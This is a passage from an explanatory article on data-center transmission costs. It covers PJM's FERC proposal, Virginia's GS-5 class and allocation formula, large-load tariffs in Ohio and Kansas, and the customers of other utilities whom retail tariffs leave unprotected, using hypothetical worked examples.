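PJM asked FERC for a 60-day comment period and an order within 120 days. If FERC agrees, comments will be due around January 15, 2027, and a decision around March 16. PJM wants to keep negotiating with its members during the comment period and may revise its November 16 proposal before FERC decides.

Consumer advocates, utilities and technology companies will have until after the new year to file their full responses to PJM's plan. Those comments will probably matter more than the answers due on December 16 in the original show cause case, because FERC suspended the requirement to answer for any PJM company that filed tariff changes on time.

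The advocates will find it hard to choose a legal route. In *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FERC can make only minor changes to a section 205 proposal. FERC could reject an inadequate cost recovery agreement, but it could not use that filing to replace rolled-in pricing with direct assignment. To do that, FERC would have to find under section 206 that the existing rules are unjust.

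FERC could make that finding in the show cause case, at least for the problems it identified in June, and could do so for regional lines through Maryland's complaint. Advocates who want FERC to change how local upgrades are paid for therefore have a reason to oppose any request to close the show cause case, even if they support the new agreement.

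## How states divide the cost among retail customers

PJM's November plan relies on state commissions to bill data centers for their upgrades. A commission can do this by changing the formula that divides transmission costs among classes of customers, or by writing stricter contract terms for very large users. In July 2026, Virginia regulators used the formula to cut a proposed increase in household bills by two-thirds. But neither method can reduce what another utility's customers owe for the same lines.

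### Dividing a bill by last year's peaks

Utilities group their customers into classes, typically residential, commercial and industrial. The state commission assigns each class a percentage of the transmission bill, called an allocation factor, and sets rates to collect that share. The factors usually depend on how much power each class was using when system-wide demand peaked. Those figures come from past records, while the cost of a new line can enter the bill soon after the line starts operating.

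Suppose one utility serves the whole hypothetical zone. A 1,000 MW data center opens, and the grid upgrades for it raise the yearly transmission cost from $800 million to $920 million. The table shows how the commission would divide that cost based on peaks from the year before the data center opened, and based on current peaks.

| Class | Old peak (MW) | Current peak (MW) | Paid before ($M) | Pays using old peaks ($M) | Pays using current peaks ($M) |
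|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 460.0 | 408.9 |
| Shops and offices | 2,400 | 2,400 | 240 | 276.0 | 245.3 |
| Factories and data center | 1,600 | 2,600 | 160 | 184.0 | 265.8 |

Households pay $60 million more than before if the state uses the old peaks, but only about $9 million more if it uses current ones. The $51 million difference comes entirely from the state's out-of-date figures, and no federal rule requires it. The data center benefits because the commission fixed its class's share before the data center arrived. If the class divides its $184 million by current demand, the data center pays about $71 million, less than the yearly cost of its own upgrades. The factories also pay less, $113 million instead of $160 million.

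If demand then stops growing, the next update corrects the shares, but households keep paying too much if more data centers open every year. A separate class for data centers would solve this only if the commission also used a forecast, because a new class has no past peaks and the old formula would charge it nothing.

### Virginia's new formula

In November 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) created a rate class called GS-5 for Dominion Energy's largest customers, starting January 1, 2027. It covers sites of 25 MW or more whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak.

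The commission had evidence that these customers were paying too little. In a study of 2024 costs, they provided a 3.01 percent return on the transmission investment assigned to them, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. Customers remaining in GS-4, the existing class for large users, provided 22.41 percent. A class's return is its payments minus its share of expenses, divided by its share of the investment, so a low return means other classes contribute more of the utility's profit.

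The study that produced the 3.01 percent figure divided costs partly by average use, but Virginia sets transmission rates using twelve monthly peaks, so the figure does not measure a subsidy in actual transmission bills. The commission treated the result as a reason to examine those rates in Dominion's next annual transmission case.

In Virginia, Dominion asked to collect about $1.5 billion through Rider T1, a separate charge on retail bills. At a hearing on July 14, 2026, commission attorney Andrew Major said that "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers remained under any of the cost allocation methods, according to Utility Dive's *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* (2026).

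The commission's order of July 31 kept the twelve monthly peaks but adjusted them for forecast growth in large loads and for the minimum demand that GS-5 customers must pay for. TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* reports that the monthly increase for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month fell from $2.90 to $0.94. The new formula moves costs between classes without reducing the total. Utility Dive reported that the adjustment for minimum demand alone cut the residential allocation factor by as much as 2.84 percent and raised the GS-4 factor by as much as 4.33 percent.

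That adjustment matters most while a data center is still growing. Suppose the hypothetical data center draws 500 MW in its first year but must pay for at least 850 MW. Households pay about $433 million of the $920 million if the commission counts only the 500 MW, and about $416 million if it counts 850 MW. Virginia could make this adjustment without knowing which data center caused which upgrade.

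### Charging for the connection itself

The July order also required Dominion to write a policy charging new or expanding large loads for their own connections. The charge is a contribution in aid of construction, a customer's payment toward equipment that the utility will own. It would apply to "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that Dominion would not need without that customer. Amazon opposed mandatory charges, and Google wanted the payments to be voluntary.

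Governor Abigail Spanberger said data centers would pay "the full cost" of the transmission infrastructure they require. TechInformed points out that the order requires less, because Dominion must first subtract the transmission revenue it expects from the customer. Suppose the hypothetical data center needs $300 million of dedicated equipment and will pay at least $85 million a year in transmission charges. It would contribute $130 million if Dominion subtracts two years of revenue, and nothing if Dominion subtracts four. Those charges are also supposed to help pay for the existing network.

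Even so, an advance payment can protect more people than a minimum bill because it should keep part of the construction cost out of the transmission owner's revenue requirement. That would lower the charge for every supplier in the zone, not only for Dominion's retail customers.

The commission did not decide how to charge for larger upgrades that serve several customers. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* puts data center costs beyond the direct connections at billions of dollars. One option before the commission is to assign these costs to GS-5 as a class. Regulators would then not have to determine which of several data centers made a line necessary, but a large factory in the class might pay for a line it did not need.

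Dominion had until late October to file the policy, which the commission will review in a new case. Microsoft had until November to appeal the July order and was preserving its ability to do so, according to Utility Dive's *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (2026).

### Contract terms in Ohio, Virginia and Kansas

The share of costs that an allocation formula assigns to a data center may go unpaid if the data center closes early or never reaches its planned size. Retail large-load tariffs, the state-approved prices and contract terms for very large customers, are meant to secure payment in those cases.

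In July 2025, Ohio's commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and other parts of the state. The law firm Vorys describes the tariff's main terms. WYDaily (2025) reported the minimum charges for Dominion's GS-5 class. In November 2025, Kansas approved a plan for Evergy, the state's largest electric utility. KGGF Radio's *KCC Approves Large Load Rate Plan with Consumer Protections* and KCLY Radio's *KCC Approves New Power Rate Plan for Large Energy Users* give the plan's terms.

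| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | Evergy, Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New large data centers, and existing ones growing by more than 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady use | New sites of 75 MW or more, and existing ones growing by that much |
| Minimum demand charged | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation | 80% of contracted demand |
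| Contract length | 8 years after a growth period of up to 4 | 14 years, including a growth period of up to 4 | At least 12 years, plus an optional growth period of 5 |
| Collateral | Higher than before, unless credit and cash are strong | $1.5 million per MW | Two years of minimum bills |

At the hypothetical zone's rate of $100,000 per MW, a data center with a 1,000 MW contract would owe at least $85 million a year for transmission on Dominion's terms and $80 million on Evergy's, however little power it used. The formula in Aligned's contract with ComEd guarantees only $64 million.

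The collateral requirements differ more. Dominion would hold $1.5 billion in collateral for a 1,000 MW site. That is more than the $900 million cost of building the hypothetical upgrades, but the collateral also secures generation and distribution charges. Evergy would require collateral equal to two years of minimum bills, or $160 million for transmission alone. AEP Ohio's increased requirements do not apply to a company that has high credit ratings and more than ten times the required collateral in cash, so some of the largest technology companies may be exempt.

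A customer that leaves AEP Ohio or Dominion early also owes an exit fee. Dominion's fee equals the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless the utility can reassign the capacity. If the hypothetical data center reached full size at once and closed after eight years, it would owe $510 million for transmission. By then, $720 million of the cost of its upgrades would still be unpaid, assuming they depreciate over 40 years. The Virginia State Corporation Commission has not yet promised exit fees to other customers. Dominion must report any it receives and propose how to treat them when the commission next reviews its rates.

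Some existing customers are exempt from parts of the Virginia rules. The Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides Dominion’s Rates and Profits Go Up* cites the Newport News shipyard, a longtime Dominion customer, as an example. New GS-5 customers must give three years' notice before reducing their demand.

Kansas set its terms through a unanimous settlement signed by Evergy, Google, the Data Center Coalition, consumer representatives and environmental groups, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections* (2025). Evergy had proposed a threshold of 100 MW and a ten-year term after the growth period. The Sierra Club (2025) credits its intervention with lowering the threshold and adding two years to the term. Missouri approved a similar plan for Evergy's utilities there eight days after Kansas did. Google signed in both states,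 which suggests that a large technology company can accept long commitments if the terms are clear.

### Results and a legal challenge in Ohio

AEP Ohio has published the most detailed evidence of a tariff's effect. The utility had stopped connecting new data centers while regulators considered its proposal, and said developers wanted about 30,000 MW. Once the tariff was in place, developers with about 13,000 MW of projects were willing to pay for an engineering study. After seeing the service plans and financial obligations, they signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

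AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied that the 30,000 MW figure was a "speculative claim to the media" that the utility had never used for planning. The fall from 13,000 MW to 5,642 MW is better evidence, because those developers were serious enough to pay for a study, but it does not show why some of them left. Some may have had no customer for their data center, and others may have found cheaper terms in another state.

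The tariff also came after AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW, about two-thirds of the nearly 18,000 MW it expects to serve by 2035. Its peak demand in recent years has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. Minimum charges for existing customers were up to 65 percent of contracted capacity, and an existing data center comes under the stricter terms only if it expands by more than 25 MW. Most of the demand AEP Ohio must build for may therefore fall under the older, less strict terms.

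The manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, where the case was pending in March 2026. They argue that the state commission relied on conjecture about future demand and that a utility should not be able to single out one industry. EPRI, a power industry research institute, quotes the commission's finding that data centers bring "industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. A downturn in computing could hit many data centers at once, which would be harder for a utility to absorb than the loss of one factory. Virginia and Kansas avoided this dispute by basing their customer classes on size or pattern of use, though data centers will probably dominate the classes in both states.

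Companies outside the technology industry took both sides in the case, which could affect households. Manufacturers joined Microsoft, Amazon and Google in proposing a rival settlement in 2024, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025). Walmart and a group representing other industrial users backed the utility's version. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel claims in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival plan would have shifted more costs to residential customers.

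Ohio has since added to the tariff. WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reported that the commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers in April 2026. In August it ordered AEP Ohio to buy energy separately for data centers that use its default supply and to charge them the entire cost, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). Energy is easier to assign this way than transmission because a utility can hold a separate auction for one customer's supply but cannot buy that customer a separate transmission network.

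### Customers a retail tariff cannot protect

A data center's minimum payments under a retail tariff protect only the customers of the utility that collects them. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines, told FERC that state tariffs may not require utilities to include minimum payments and demand levels in wholesale rates.

The cost to other suppliers' customers can be large. The utility and the rural cooperative that share the hypothetical zone have 6,000 MW and 2,000 MW of older demand, respectively. The data center has a 1,000 MW retail contract with the utility, with an 85 percent minimum, and its upgrades cost $120 million a year. The state commission credits the utility's other customers with everything the data center pays. The table shows how much more each group pays for transmission than before the project, in millions of dollars a year.

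| Demand that arrives | Utility's other customers | Cooperative's customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | +13.3 | +4.4 |
| 500 MW | +11.5 | +16.5 |
| None | −7.8 | +30.0 |

If the data center never opens, the retail tariff leaves the utility's other customers paying less than before. The cooperative's customers pay $30 million more, because they owe a quarter of the cost of the unused upgrades and receive none of the data center's money. A stricter retail tariff would save the utility's other customers more without helping the cooperative's customers, while FERC's proposed cost recovery agreement would help both groups.

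Evergy's tariff cannot protect Kansans from the cost of regional lines built for large loads that never appear. The Kansas Corporation Commission told FERC that there would then be "only existing customers to pay for generational expansions of the transmission grid".

Kansas belongs to the Southwest Power Pool, which shares the cost of its largest lines across the whole region. If the pool adds a 345 kV line costing $120 million a year for data centers planned in Oklahoma, and Kansas has 15 percent of the region's demand, Kansans would owe $18 million a year. The Kansas commission cannot charge a data center in Oklahoma, and if developers cancel the projects, no data center will be there to pay. Oklahoma could collect minimum payments or exit fees from the developers, but an Oklahoma retail tariff would not ordinarily send that money to Kansas.

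Better forecasts could prevent some of these lines from being built. A retail tariff helps only if the utility reports the reduced demand to its grid operator. The Ohio manufacturers claim that AEP Ohio's lower contract total "has not changed what AEP is telling PJM about future demand". If they are right, PJM could still plan regional lines for projects that the Ohio tariff has already discouraged.

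Pennsylvania is trying to reach these costs through permits instead of rates. An executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro issued on August 18, 2026 offers faster state permitting to data centers above 25 MW that sign a binding agreement to meet the state's standards. Utility Dive reports that the standards include paying "all costs caused in whole or in part" by the project, including network upgrades. That wording is broad enough to cover regional lines. But a developer can decline to sign and accept a slower review, and Pennsylvania would still need a way to measure costs in other states and reimburse the customers who paid them.

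### The data that state commissioners want

Like Iowa's chair, other state regulators at the February 2026 meeting wanted to see which transmission costs data centers had caused. Chair Bagot of Virginia wanted grid operators to help states identify those costs, and Chair Myers of Arizona called assigning them to the correct category "kind of a top priority", according to the transcript that FERC cites.

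FERC's proposed database would help most with the kind of charge Virginia is developing. A commission could compare a utility's proposed contribution from a data center with the published cost of the data center's substation and connecting line. It could also see the costs of shared upgrades from local planning, which Virginia has not yet decided how to assign. The database would not help with Kansas's main problem, because it would leave out regional lines.

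To correct an out-of-date allocation formula, a commission needs current or forecast peak demand for each customer class, not a list of upgrades. It can require the utilities it regulates to provide this data. Virginia reduced the increase for households before any federal database existed, so other states with similar formulas don't need to wait for FERC to act.

The database may also omit the names of the companies whose data centers need the upgrades, because it would list upgrades by service request, and the request usually comes from the data center's supplier. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel told FERC that consumers and regulators have a right to know who is seeking large connections. A state commission can ask a utility it regulates which data center a request is for, but it generally has no such power over a utility in another state, even when customers in its own state are helping to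 pay for the upgrade.
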